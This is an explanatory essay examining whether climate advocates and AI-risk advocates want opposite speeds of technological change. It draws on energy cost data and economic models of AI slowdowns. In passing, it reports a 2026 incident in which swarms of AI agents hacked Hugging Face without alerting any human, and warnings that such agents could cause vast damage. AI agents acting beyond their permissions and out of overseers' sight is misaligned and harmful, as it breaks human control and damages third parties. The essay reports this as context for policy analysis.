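# Do climate advocacy and AI-risk advocacy pull in opposite directions on the pace of technological change?

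## The claimed conflict and what it assumes

Climate advocates campaign and work on policy to limit global warming, and they often ask governments and companies to adopt clean energy faster. AI-risk advocates campaign and work on policy to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including a loss of human control over it. They often ask for AI to be developed more slowly, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to agree with them. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters of a slowdown, though they differ on how to bring one about.

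Someone who holds both views seems to want technology to go faster and slower at the same time. Spelled out, the charge is this:

1. Limiting climate change requires faster technological progress.
2. Avoiding a catastrophe from AI requires slower technological progress.
3. Technological progress has one speed, so nobody can hasten it in one field without hastening it in the others.
4. Therefore, whoever advances one of the two causes sets back the other.

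Nobody appears to have defended this argument at length. It has no standard statement in a book or paper, and the four lines above are a reconstruction from works that set climate change and AI side by side for some other purpose. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, likens the two because people in both fields fear a point of no return and because both problems now wait on political will more than on technical ideas. How fast technology should move does not come up. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, complains that people argue about which threat is bigger when the real difference lies in how soon each arrives. Timing is also the subject of *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, which weighs the two dates in order to decide which problem deserves attention first. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most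 of what a person can.)

*The Looming Climate vs. AI Civil War*, published in the conservative American magazine The American Mind, predicts a clash between the climate industry and the AI industry, because data centres need a great deal of electricity and many companies have promised to cut emissions. But that clash is between two groups of investors, and campaigners who want to slow AI because they fear losing control of it belong to neither side.

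### Pace and direction, invention and deployment

The pace of technological change is how fast people invent new technologies and put them to use, across all fields unless the context names one. Its direction is how research and investment are divided among technologies. A government that doubles all its research budgets is trying to change the pace, while one that moves money from oil exploration to batteries without changing the total is changing the direction.

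Invention, which means making a technology work for the first time, is also distinct from deployment, which means building it and using it widely. A record-breaking solar cell in a laboratory prevents no emissions until factories make it and people install it, so a climate advocate may care much more about deployment than about invention. The balance is different for AI, because a system can do harm before anyone sells it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a paper in economic theory, accordingly refers to restraint in development or deployment. In its model, society learns about a dangerous technology partly by using it and partly by waiting. Using it is risky because nobody can undo the step, while waiting delays benefits that impatient people want sooner. Going slowly at first keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

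Public debate tends to blur these distinctions. Stirling (2009), in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability and Development*, observed that politicians ask "how fast?" and "who leads?" about innovation but neglect "which way?", and treat people who object to a particular direction as opponents of technology in general. Technology's Stories' *Which Way?* makes the same complaint about policy debates in which people see technology in a "one-track fashion". If technology has only one track, people can argue only about its speed. This assumption probably does more than any evidence to make the conflict seem obvious.

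### Why the conflict depends on a single speed

In the first two premises, "technological progress" can mean technology as a whole or the particular technologies each movement has in mind. If it means technology as a whole, the conflict follows directly and the claim about a single speed is hardly needed, but both premises become much harder to believe.

Tomlinson, Torrance and Ripple (2023), in *Scientists' Warning on Technology*, set out the climate premise with an old formula, I = P × A × T, where I is humanity's impact on the environment, P is population, A is affluence (wealth per person) and T is the impact per unit of wealth. If population grows by 2% in a year and affluence by 4%, T has to fall by about 6% just to hold the impact steady. In that sense the premise calls for speed, but T measures how dirty production is, not how much technology there is. A cheaper way to extract oil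 is technological progress and can push total impact up, while a cheaper battery can push it down. Tomlinson and colleagues blame current technologies for worsening climate change and want society to phase some of them out as soon as possible. Clancy, in *When technology goes bad*, summarises a general case for a faster pace: new technology has on average done people more good than harm, although the future may differ from the past. That is a reason to favour innovation, but it does not show that every kind of innovation helps the climate.

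The AI premise extends more plausibly to technology as a whole. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes a "pacing problem", in which laws and institutions adapt slowly and so fall further behind as science speeds up. AI could make this worse by speeding up work in other fields, such as the biotechnology that makes it easier to engineer a pathogen. Someone persuaded by this might well want everything to slow down, but advocates of slower AI usually ask for something else. Amodei, quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, speaks of "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement", with the stated purpose of giving risk prevention time to keep up. This request concerns the speed of capabilities research relative to the speed of prevention. If research on capabilities and research on safety both slowed by half, safety researchers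 would be just as far behind when each new capability arrived. Only the slow-moving parts of prevention, such as legislation, would benefit.

So the fairer reading of the premises is narrower. Climate advocates want faster clean energy, and AI-risk advocates want slower frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These two wishes do not contradict each other. To get a conflict out of them one has to add that clean energy and frontier AI speed up and slow down together, and this is exactly what premise 3 claims. **The whole argument rests on it.**

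The size of the conflict depends on how strongly progress in clean energy is linked to progress in AI. Suppose a policy speeds up clean energy by 10% and, as a side effect, speeds up frontier AI by s times 10%. If all technology moves at a single speed, s is one. If s is zero, the two causes can ignore each other. Values in between give a partial conflict, in which climate advocates set back AI-risk advocates to a real but limited extent. And s could be negative. Bauer and Wagner, two climate economists writing in 2026, point out that the AI buildout and the green transition each require trillions of dollars of upfront investment. If the two compete for the same money, hastening one could delay the other, and the causes would help each other. The effect of AI on energy may also differ from the effect of energy on AI, so the two effects need separate estimates.

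There is some support for a positive link between green innovation and other innovation. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), even if green innovation became a major share of all innovation, the rest would grow at similar or greater rates, in some cases because the two are intertwined. AI is also a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy, so slowing it could affect many fields at once.

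Linked technologies need not all move at a single speed, though, and even economists who use that assumption do not take it literally. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model all technology as moving along one path. They find that faster movement usually lowers existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. They warn, however, that this result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up in perfect balance. In practice, they write, people may often be able to hasten or delay particular technologies, for example by supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens. The headline of *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article that draws on their paper, presents faster AI as the solution to AI risk, but their result does not cover speeding up AI alone.

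### The range of opinion inside each movement

Even the narrower premises do not describe everyone. Climate advocates range from ecomodernists, who expect new technology to let economies grow without wrecking the environment, to supporters of degrowth, who want rich economies to produce and consume less. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* sorts environmentalists by whether they accept that society should have abundant energy. Degrowth environmentalists reject this, while alternative-energy environmentalists accept it but want the energy to come from renewables, nuclear power or newer sources such as fusion. According to the essay, the alternative-energy group is the most influential part of the movement. Committed supporters of degrowth reject the claim that climate change requires faster technological progress.

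AI-risk advocates disagree with one another too. PauseAI, an international campaign group founded in 2023, calls for a pause in frontier AI development. Amodei's milder plan starts with placing outside safety reviewers in AI companies, followed by common standards among democracies and eventually global agreements. Other people who take the danger seriously have asked whether AI should come sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the argument that an early superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would spare humanity from facing several other technological risks first. It puts those other risks at about 8% in total, against 10% for AI. Its main objection is that hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe, which could cancel the benefit. It favours slower work on dangerous technologies and faster work on protective ones.

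A person can want a pause on frontier AI without objecting to specialised AI, which does one task, such as forecasting the weather or balancing a power grid.

### Three answers

One argument that the two causes conflict is that AI is itself a climate technology. The computer scientist Andrew Ng came close to making it in December 2023, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He called AI a critical part of the response to climate change, cited Microsoft's weather and climate model ClimaX, and asked legislators to count the risks that AI lowers as well as those it raises. The principle is sound, but the result depends on the numbers. In an illustrative calculation, Ng multiplied three guesses: a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system goes rogue in a way that aims at wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it, and a 1% chance that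 it acquires the means. The product is one in ten million over a century. With a risk that small, almost any benefit to the climate would outweigh it. With the 10% risk in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, the same method could easily favour delay. Ng's figures also predate the incidents of 2026. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts how swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face that year without alerting any human.

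Tomlinson and colleagues provide a clearer example of conflict between the two causes. They list existential threats from future superintelligences among the risks of AI, but they still want society to pursue AI and clean energy "with vigor", alongside research on preventing harm, because current technologies do such severe damage. An advocate of a pause could not accept that advice. Tomlinson and colleagues do not discuss this disagreement.

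Others, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, hold that climate advocacy and AI-risk advocacy both slow technology. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "de-growth" among the names for a six-decade campaign against technology. The investor Peter Thiel has similarly paired the climate activist Greta Thunberg with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, without the hostility, also trace recent calls for an AI pause back to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome. This view is partly true of degrowth, but it fits badly with the many climate advocates who want more solar power, more batteries and in some cases more reactors. Andreessen's own manifesto asks for nuclear fission, fusion and unlimited clean energy. The view also contradicts the argument that the two movements conflict,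 since it has both of them slowing technology.

The two movements may also be concerned with different technologies and so need not conflict. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) treats climate policy as a model for handling AI. Governments advanced low-emission technologies ahead of others to prevent harm, and they might likewise advance protective technologies ahead of risky ones in other fields. On this view, climate advocates and AI-risk advocates are making the same kind of request. Of the three answers, this one fits the narrower premises best, but it does not follow that the movements can never conflict.

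### Three routes to a real conflict

The most general way the two causes could conflict is through the overall speed of technological change. If progress in one field is linked strongly enough to progress in others, success for climate advocates would speed up AI and success for AI-risk advocates would slow clean energy, even if neither group intended it.

The two movements could also conflict over AI's effect on emissions, whether or not technology as a whole has one speed. Slowing AI would harm the climate if AI prevents more emissions than it causes, but would serve both movements if it causes more. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) supports the second case, using a model that links the economy, emissions, warming and the damage from warming. The effect also depends on the kind of AI. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) examined prominent claims that AI helps the climate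 and found that most of them concerned "traditional" AI, which has a much lower environmental impact than consumer generative tools. Beyond Fossil Fuels campaigns on the subject, so it is not neutral, but if it is right, a pause confined to frontier models would sacrifice few of the claimed benefits.

The last way the two movements could affect each other is through shared policies and coalitions. Even if their goals are compatible, they can want opposite votes on the same bill. Bauer and Wagner recommend permitting reform to help both renewable projects and data centres overcome local resistance. A climate advocate might welcome that reform for the wind farms, while a supporter of slower AI might oppose it because of the data centres. Other measures could unite them. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative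 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, and PauseAI's *Environmental impact of AI* urges readers to organise protests at data centres with climate activists. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that PauseAI organised a 2026 protest march in London with Pull the Plug, a group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, and that about 300 people were there at its peak. The Understanding AI article expresses doubt that such groups will hold together, because some opponents of the AI industry regard talk of human extinction as part of the industry's hype.

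## Why climate change favours faster clean technology, and what climate advocates want slowed

Oceans and plants absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and much of the rest accumulates in the air, where it stays for centuries. Warming therefore depends on the total that people have emitted since industrialisation began, and hardly at all on when they emitted it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming. People now emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds a little under 0.02°C each year.

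Delaying emissions cuts adds warming even if the cuts themselves stay the same. Suppose emissions fall in a straight line from today's 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to zero over 30 years. They would total 600 billion tonnes and cause about 0.27°C of further warming. If emissions instead stayed at today's level for ten years before the same cuts began, they would add another 400 billion tonnes, or about 0.18°C. The world would end up with the same clean technology either way, but after the delay it would stay warmer for centuries unless people removed the extra carbon dioxide from the air.

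Down To Earth's *COP31* summarises the latest projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. Policies that governments had put into effect by August 2026 would lead to about 2.9°C of warming by 2100, and the policies they have announced would lead to about 2.5°C. On a path to net-zero emissions by 2050, warming would peak at around 1.7°C and fall below 1.5°C by 2100. In the previous year's version, the IEA attributed the decline after the peak largely to active removal of carbon dioxide.

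### Experience curves

The usual argument against a government waiting for clean technology to get cheaper is that it gets cheaper because people make and buy it. According to the experience curve, or Wright's law, a technology's cost falls regularly with each doubling of the total number of units ever made.

Suppose a solar panel costs $100 and the cost falls by 20% with each doubling. After one doubling it costs $80, after two it costs $64, and after five it costs 100 × 0.8⁵, or about $33. Five doublings mean 32 times the original cumulative output. If cumulative output grows at a rate g per year, getting there takes ln 32 / ln(1 + g) years:

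- at 25% a year, about 15.5 years
- at 40% a year, about 10.3 years

So buyers who raise the growth rate from 25% to 40% bring the $33 panel forward by about five years for everyone, including countries that bought none of the expensive early panels. This is the main economic reason for subsidising a clean technology before it can compete.

It is uncertain whether buying clean technology early makes it cheaper sooner. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compare Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production grows, with a generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. The two rules forecast about equally well because production of the improving technologies has grown exponentially for decades, which makes the effect of output hard to separate from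 the effect of time. Way and colleagues also accept that experience does not lower costs directly but accompanies things that do, such as research and effort. If Moore's law is correct, buying solar panels early would not make them cheaper any sooner, though it would still prevent emissions in the meantime.

Most technologies do not improve like this. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better methods of extraction have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. The cost of carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and buries it, has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar power, meanwhile, costs less than a thousandth of what it did in 1958. Experience curves therefore give climate advocates a reason to hurry only some technologies, such as solar power.

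### What a fast transition would save

Way and colleagues used these curves to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels. Earlier researchers had tested the method on 50 technologies. They took a series of past dates, made forecasts up to 20 years ahead using only the data available at each date, and compared them with what happened. Across roughly 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Way and colleagues ran a similar test on the main clean technologies, and for solar, wind and batteries most of the actual costs fell within the forecast range. The models that inform international climate policy had done much worse on solar power. The cost of solar systems fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, but the average fall across 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%.

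They then estimated the cost of three energy futures up to 2070. Fossil fuels disappear from the energy system by around 2050 in the first and by around 2070 in the second, and remain dominant in the third. All three supply the same energy services, with demand growing by 2% a year. For each future, the team simulated many possible cost paths and added up the spending, including storage and extra power lines, with later spending discounted.

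The fast transition came out cheapest. Compared with staying on fossil fuels, it saved about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and about $5 trillion at 5%, before counting any benefit from a cooler climate. It had roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper than staying on fossil fuels. The slow transition saved less because the world would keep paying for fossil fuels for decades before switching to cheap energy.

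These forecasts give the cost of clean energy if people build it at a given rate. Way and colleagues do not predict that anyone will, and they expect that governments will have to stimulate demand and discourage fossil fuels. The forecasts are least certain for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. The fast transition needs them for long-term storage and for uses that are hard to electrify, but the record of their costs is short and erratic.

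Events since 2022 have supported the cost forecasts more than the hope of a fast transition. The IEA's *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding*, which presents its 2026 technology review, reports that about 80% of the world's solar and wind generation now costs less than coal or gas power, and that battery prices have fallen by 75% in ten years. The comparison with coal and gas is between generating costs, so it leaves out much of the expense of balancing a grid that relies on weather. *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, by the American research organisation RMI, finds that the fast-improving technologies have far exceeded scenarios based on current or stated policies but are still growing too slowly for net zero by 2050.

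### Invention or deployment

How much climate advocates need faster invention depends on how far existing technologies, such as cheap solar panels and batteries, can cut emissions. Lavery, in *IEA report finds innovation must occur faster than ever before*, cites an older IEA estimate that around half of the emission cuts on the way to net zero would come from technologies still at the demonstration stage, such as steel made with hydrogen. In 2023 the IEA lowered the share to about 35%.

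The 35% figure refers to emissions cuts in the year 2050. Warming depends on total emissions over time, so a tonne avoided in 2027 counts as much as one avoided in 2050, and nearly all the cuts available in the next few years come from things people can already buy. The 35% figure therefore overstates how much of the avoided warming depends on new inventions.

IEEFA, a research institute that favours a move away from fossil fuels, cites the IEA's finding that renewables, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency will provide over 82% of the necessary emissions reductions. Some of that 82% may come from technology that is not yet mature, since switching a steelworks to hydrogen also counts as fuel switching.

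People who put deployment first can point out that new inventions spread slowly. The IEA thinks fusion, new ways of making cement and similar early-stage technologies are unlikely to win large market shares within a decade. Solar panels and batteries became cheap largely through mass production, which laboratory research cannot replace. People who put invention first can answer that somebody has to develop a technology before deployment can lower its cost. They can also argue that governments neglect research. According to the IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress*, its member countries spend about 0.05% of GDP on public energy research, half of what they spent after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

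According to the same IEA page, AI's share of venture capital rose to almost 30% in 2025 while energy's share shrank, and energy start-ups now face stiff competition from AI firms for money. This is some evidence that a faster AI industry could slow clean energy, at least among young companies. It does not show how much energy investment AI has displaced, because higher interest rates had been reducing venture capital for energy since 2022.

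Both sides of the dispute are right about different industries. In electricity and cars, where the technology works and is getting cheaper, the bottlenecks are mostly grids, permits and money. Steel, cement and long-distance aviation still need demonstration plants and, in some cases, new methods. A policy that sped up invention but did nothing about power lines would miss most of the emissions cuts available before 2035.

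### Does faith in technology cause delay?

Some climate researchers distrust promises of faster innovation. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli et al., 2020) lists 12 kinds of argument that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. One is technological optimism, the belief that future progress will bring emissions down quickly. Examples include a British minister who had heard that electric planes were "on the horizon". The researchers complain that such promises are repeatedly missed and replaced by new ones. If a government decides not to restrain flying in 2026 because it has been promised clean aircraft in 2040, the emissions in between are permanent even if the aircraft arrive.

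Lamb and colleagues concede that optimism is sometimes warranted and that people may offer these arguments in good faith. They object to claims that often accompany the optimism, such as that rapid growth in renewables makes strict policy unnecessary. Critics replied that a list of phrases cannot identify delay, because an oil exporter and a country replacing its power stations can say the same thing about technology and mean the opposite. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, largely accept this. They recommend judging speakers by their interests, actions (such as how they vote or invest) and track record.

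Survey evidence goes against the charge. Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, put the 12 arguments to a representative sample of 1,580 Americans. In their DeSmog article, *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), they report that most respondents expected innovation to play a central part in solving climate change, and that these respondents were more likely than others to support climate policy. The most damaging belief was that other countries should act first. A single survey cannot show that optimism causes support. It also measured what the public believes, whereas Lamb and colleagues worry mainly about how interest groups use such beliefs.

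Stern (2020) replies in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that people who insist on transformational change and reject smaller steps can also cause delay. Way and colleagues blame 40 years of weak climate policy largely on the overly pessimistic belief that clean energy would be expensive.

The charge is strongest for carbon capture. At COP31, the United Nations climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, the final draft text called for carbon capture on an enormous scale but did not mention fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that opponents warned countries could use the technology to justify continued production. They had reason to worry, since costs have stayed flat and almost 90% of announced projects have yet to reach a final investment decision. Climate Action Network, a global coalition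 of campaign groups, went further and also called carbon dioxide removal a dangerous distraction, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. That position is harder to defend for anyone who still wants to return to 1.5°C, because the IEA's path back depends on removal.

### What climate advocates want stopped

Most of the movement demands an end to fossil fuels, starting with new projects. After COP31, the campaign group 350.org called for clear timelines for leaving coal, oil and gas, as FBC News' *COP31 ends without agreement on fossil fuel* reports. Oil Change International, in a statement carried by Common Dreams' *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* (2025), asked for both no new fossil fuels and a rapid move to renewables. The IEA's net-zero path partly supports these demands. It needs no new conventional oil and gas projects with long lead times, but it includes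 investment in existing fields. Governments have not agreed to end fossil fuels, and the summit ended without an overall deal because the European Union, Panama and others rejected a text that left fossil fuels out. Common Dreams' *'COP31 Was a Colossal Failure'* names Saudi Arabia and Russia among the producers that lobbied to keep them out of the text.

Some climate advocates want to stop solar geoengineering before it exists at scale, whereas stopping fossil expansion usually means stopping the use of an old technology. Solar geoengineering would reflect a little sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and other academics launched a campaign for an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would agree not to fund development of the technology, allow outdoor experiments,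 grant patents, deploy it, or support it as a policy option in international bodies. The campaigners doubt that the world could govern the technology fairly and fear that the prospect of it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

Stopping the spraying suddenly would also be dangerous. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two but the carbon dioxide stays, so decades of hidden warming would arrive quickly. Other climate scientists think ignorance is the greater danger, and in 2023 more than 60 of them, including James Hansen, signed an open letter in favour of research. The non-use agreement resembles a pause on frontier AI more closely than anything else climate advocates ask for, because it would restrict development as well as use.

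Climate advocates disagree about nuclear power. Greenpeace opposes it, while ecomodernists want much more of it. The cost figures support critics of new reactors. Way and colleagues found that, at a 1.4% discount rate, a transition led by nuclear power would cost about $25 trillion more than staying on fossil fuels. This is not a reason to close reactors that already run, and closing them early can raise emissions if coal or gas replaces their output.

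Supporters of degrowth want to slow economic growth because they doubt that technology can cut emissions fast enough while production keeps rising. In the IEA's net-zero path, oil and gas use eventually falls by 7% a year. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, oil and gas use per dollar of output has to fall by 9.7% a year. With no growth, it has to fall by 7%. Degrowth makes the task easier, but most of the work remains, including building wind farms, so supporters of degrowth, like ecomodernists, have reason to want faster clean technology.

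### Faster than what?

Climate advocates want faster progress on solar panels, batteries, power lines and low-carbon steel, but not on technology in general. The energy figures for 2025 show why. According to the IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration*, the world added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity that year. Renewables and nuclear power together met nearly 60% of the growth in demand. Fossil fuels supplied most of the rest, and carbon dioxide emissions from energy still rose slightly.

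Clean technology had never grown so fast, but not fast enough to overtake demand. If data centres, factories and oil drilling had grown as quickly as wind and solar, emissions would have risen more. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2023), in *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy*, accordingly write about redirecting innovation towards green technologies. The climate case for speed is about how fast clean energy grows relative to energy demand and fossil fuel supply, much as Amodei's case for slower AI is about how fast capabilities advance relative to prevention.

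## Why AI risk is said to call for slower AI, and what its advocates want faster

AI-risk advocates give two main reasons for slowing frontier AI. A delay would let safety research and public institutions catch up, and let people discover dangers before taking an irreversible step. Catching up requires safety work during the delay. Discovering a danger is useful even if nobody can fix it, because people can then decide not to go ahead.

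### Time to catch up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that prevention now needs more time because AI systems help to build their successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months, more powerful agents behaving similarly could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

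Governments need time as well. As Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that spent those four years on a single law would have designed it for models far less capable than those in use when it passed.

A delay may not help much if it comes too early. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues for taking a slowdown seriously but records the objection that safety work goes best just before the dangerous system arrives. On that view, companies should get as close to building that system as they can and then stop. Amodei answers that current models are already "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. That answer would have been much less convincing in 2022, when there were no capable agents to study.

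### Learning by doing and by waiting

The second reason for delay is that people can learn about a technology by waiting, even if nobody makes it safer in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* describes a trade-off between learning by doing, which may be irreversible, and learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after years of use, so neither way of learning can fully replace the other.

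An example with invented numbers shows why irreversibility matters. A technology has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. In each of two periods, using it brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period. By the second period, researchers will know whether it is safe, whether or not anyone has used it.

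- Building it now, with no way back, is worth 2 + 2 = 4.
- Waiting, and then building it only if it is safe, is worth 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- Building it now would be worth 2 + 8 = 10 if people could switch it off later.

Waiting beats building now only because nobody can switch the technology off and researchers can learn about its safety while they wait. If they could learn only from use, waiting would be worth 2, and the best choice would be a small trial. A trial at a tenth of full scale would yield 0.2 in the first period and reveal whether the technology was safe. In the second period, full use of a safe technology would add 8, and being stuck with a small dangerous one would subtract 0.6, making the trial worth 7.6 in total.

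Now suppose that waiting does reveal whether the technology is safe, but that a company makes the decision and bears only half of any loss. For the company, building now is worth 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15) = 10 and waiting is worth 8. It builds, although waiting would be worth twice as much to society as building now. A regulator could prevent this by forbidding the technology in the first period and allowing it in the second if it turned out to be safe.

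This is a simple adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the scale the technology may reach at each date and decides how far to raise the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and does as it likes. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first addresses the problem that companies usually know more about their products than regulators do. Under the rule, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology, whatever the company privately learns and however little it cares about harm to others. No other tax or rule can guarantee more. The guarantee holds because the company in the model is never more cautious than society, so if it stays below the cap, it must have learned, or expect to learn, something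 that would make society hold back too.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep its rule in place. A company that expects a rule to change may try to influence the change, for instance by holding back or rushing ahead. If the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both gives the guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

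The theorems need strong assumptions. They assume that more of the technology is either always better or always worse. They also assume that there is only one company, that it knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator can see how far it has scaled up and can stop it. The guarantee would fail if there were a rival abroad, out of the regulator's reach. The theorems also don't show how high the cap should be. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack came to light, Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves wrote that the best-known call for a pause, from 2023, had been premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

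The same model can include safeguards that catch up with the technology. If safeguards can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, but work more slowly the larger its scale, then waiting gives people time to learn whether the technology is good or bad and gives the safeguards time to work. The adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in this case.

### How gradual should adoption be?

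Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, estimate how long such caution might last. In their model, a new technology raises economic growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot give it up. Society learns only by waiting. Their illustration uses these figures:

- There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average.
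- Half of the industries using the technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back.
- The damage in each industry is between one and five times its output.
- The discount rate is 4%, and the economy grows by 2% a year without the technology.

The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts because it also allows for lesser disasters. The probability that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous industries and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

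In the model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, partly because a disaster would do more damage as the technology's capabilities grow. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay at the start makes little difference. This result depends on the damage being large. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

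Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion also depends on the assumption that people learn nothing about AI's dangers by using it. They accept that early use might reveal dangers, which would justify trials in a few industries. Gans (2024), who studies how learning about harms affects the best rate of AI adoption, points out a drawback of legal caution, citing a 35% fall in implant patenting after a possible extension of product liability law. Because Acemoglu and Lensman's model concerns the adoption of AI, it is of little help in deciding whether companies should train more capable systems, which is what worries many AI-risk advocates most.

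The model does support some kinds of restraint. Companies that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too fast, and a uniform tax on AI cannot change which industries adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, while letting other industries decide whether to use it. Such a rule could still allow AI in weather forecasting.

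### Growth against extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman have to assume that the discount rate exceeds the growth rate, which rules out the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers that possibility. AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a fixed chance of human extinction each year. People should keep using it as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and g is the growth rate. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. At a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is 6% and AI is worth using. At 2% it is 12%, more than the 10% growth, and people should not start.

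As people get richer, v rises, so even with a 1% annual extinction risk they should eventually stop using AI. When they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they should use AI for the equivalent of 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

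In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. This makes it a transition risk, unlike a state risk, which continues for as long as the world stays in a given technological condition. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking in four cases:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
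|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing, and many economists prefer values of γ above 1. In the lower rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because very rich people gain little from consuming more. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk. Surviving a disease and surviving AI are both ways of staying alive, so the benefit does not shrink as people get richer.

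This makes lost lives, more than lost income, the main harm from delaying AI. Jones assumes that AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so each year of delay would mean extra deaths equal to about 0.5% of the population. If only people now alive count, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. If future generations count too, a smaller reduction would be enough.

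So a cutoff of 29% is not an argument against a pause. People can use it to decide whether to accept a given risk, but not whether to wait for a smaller one. Jones notes that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build it.

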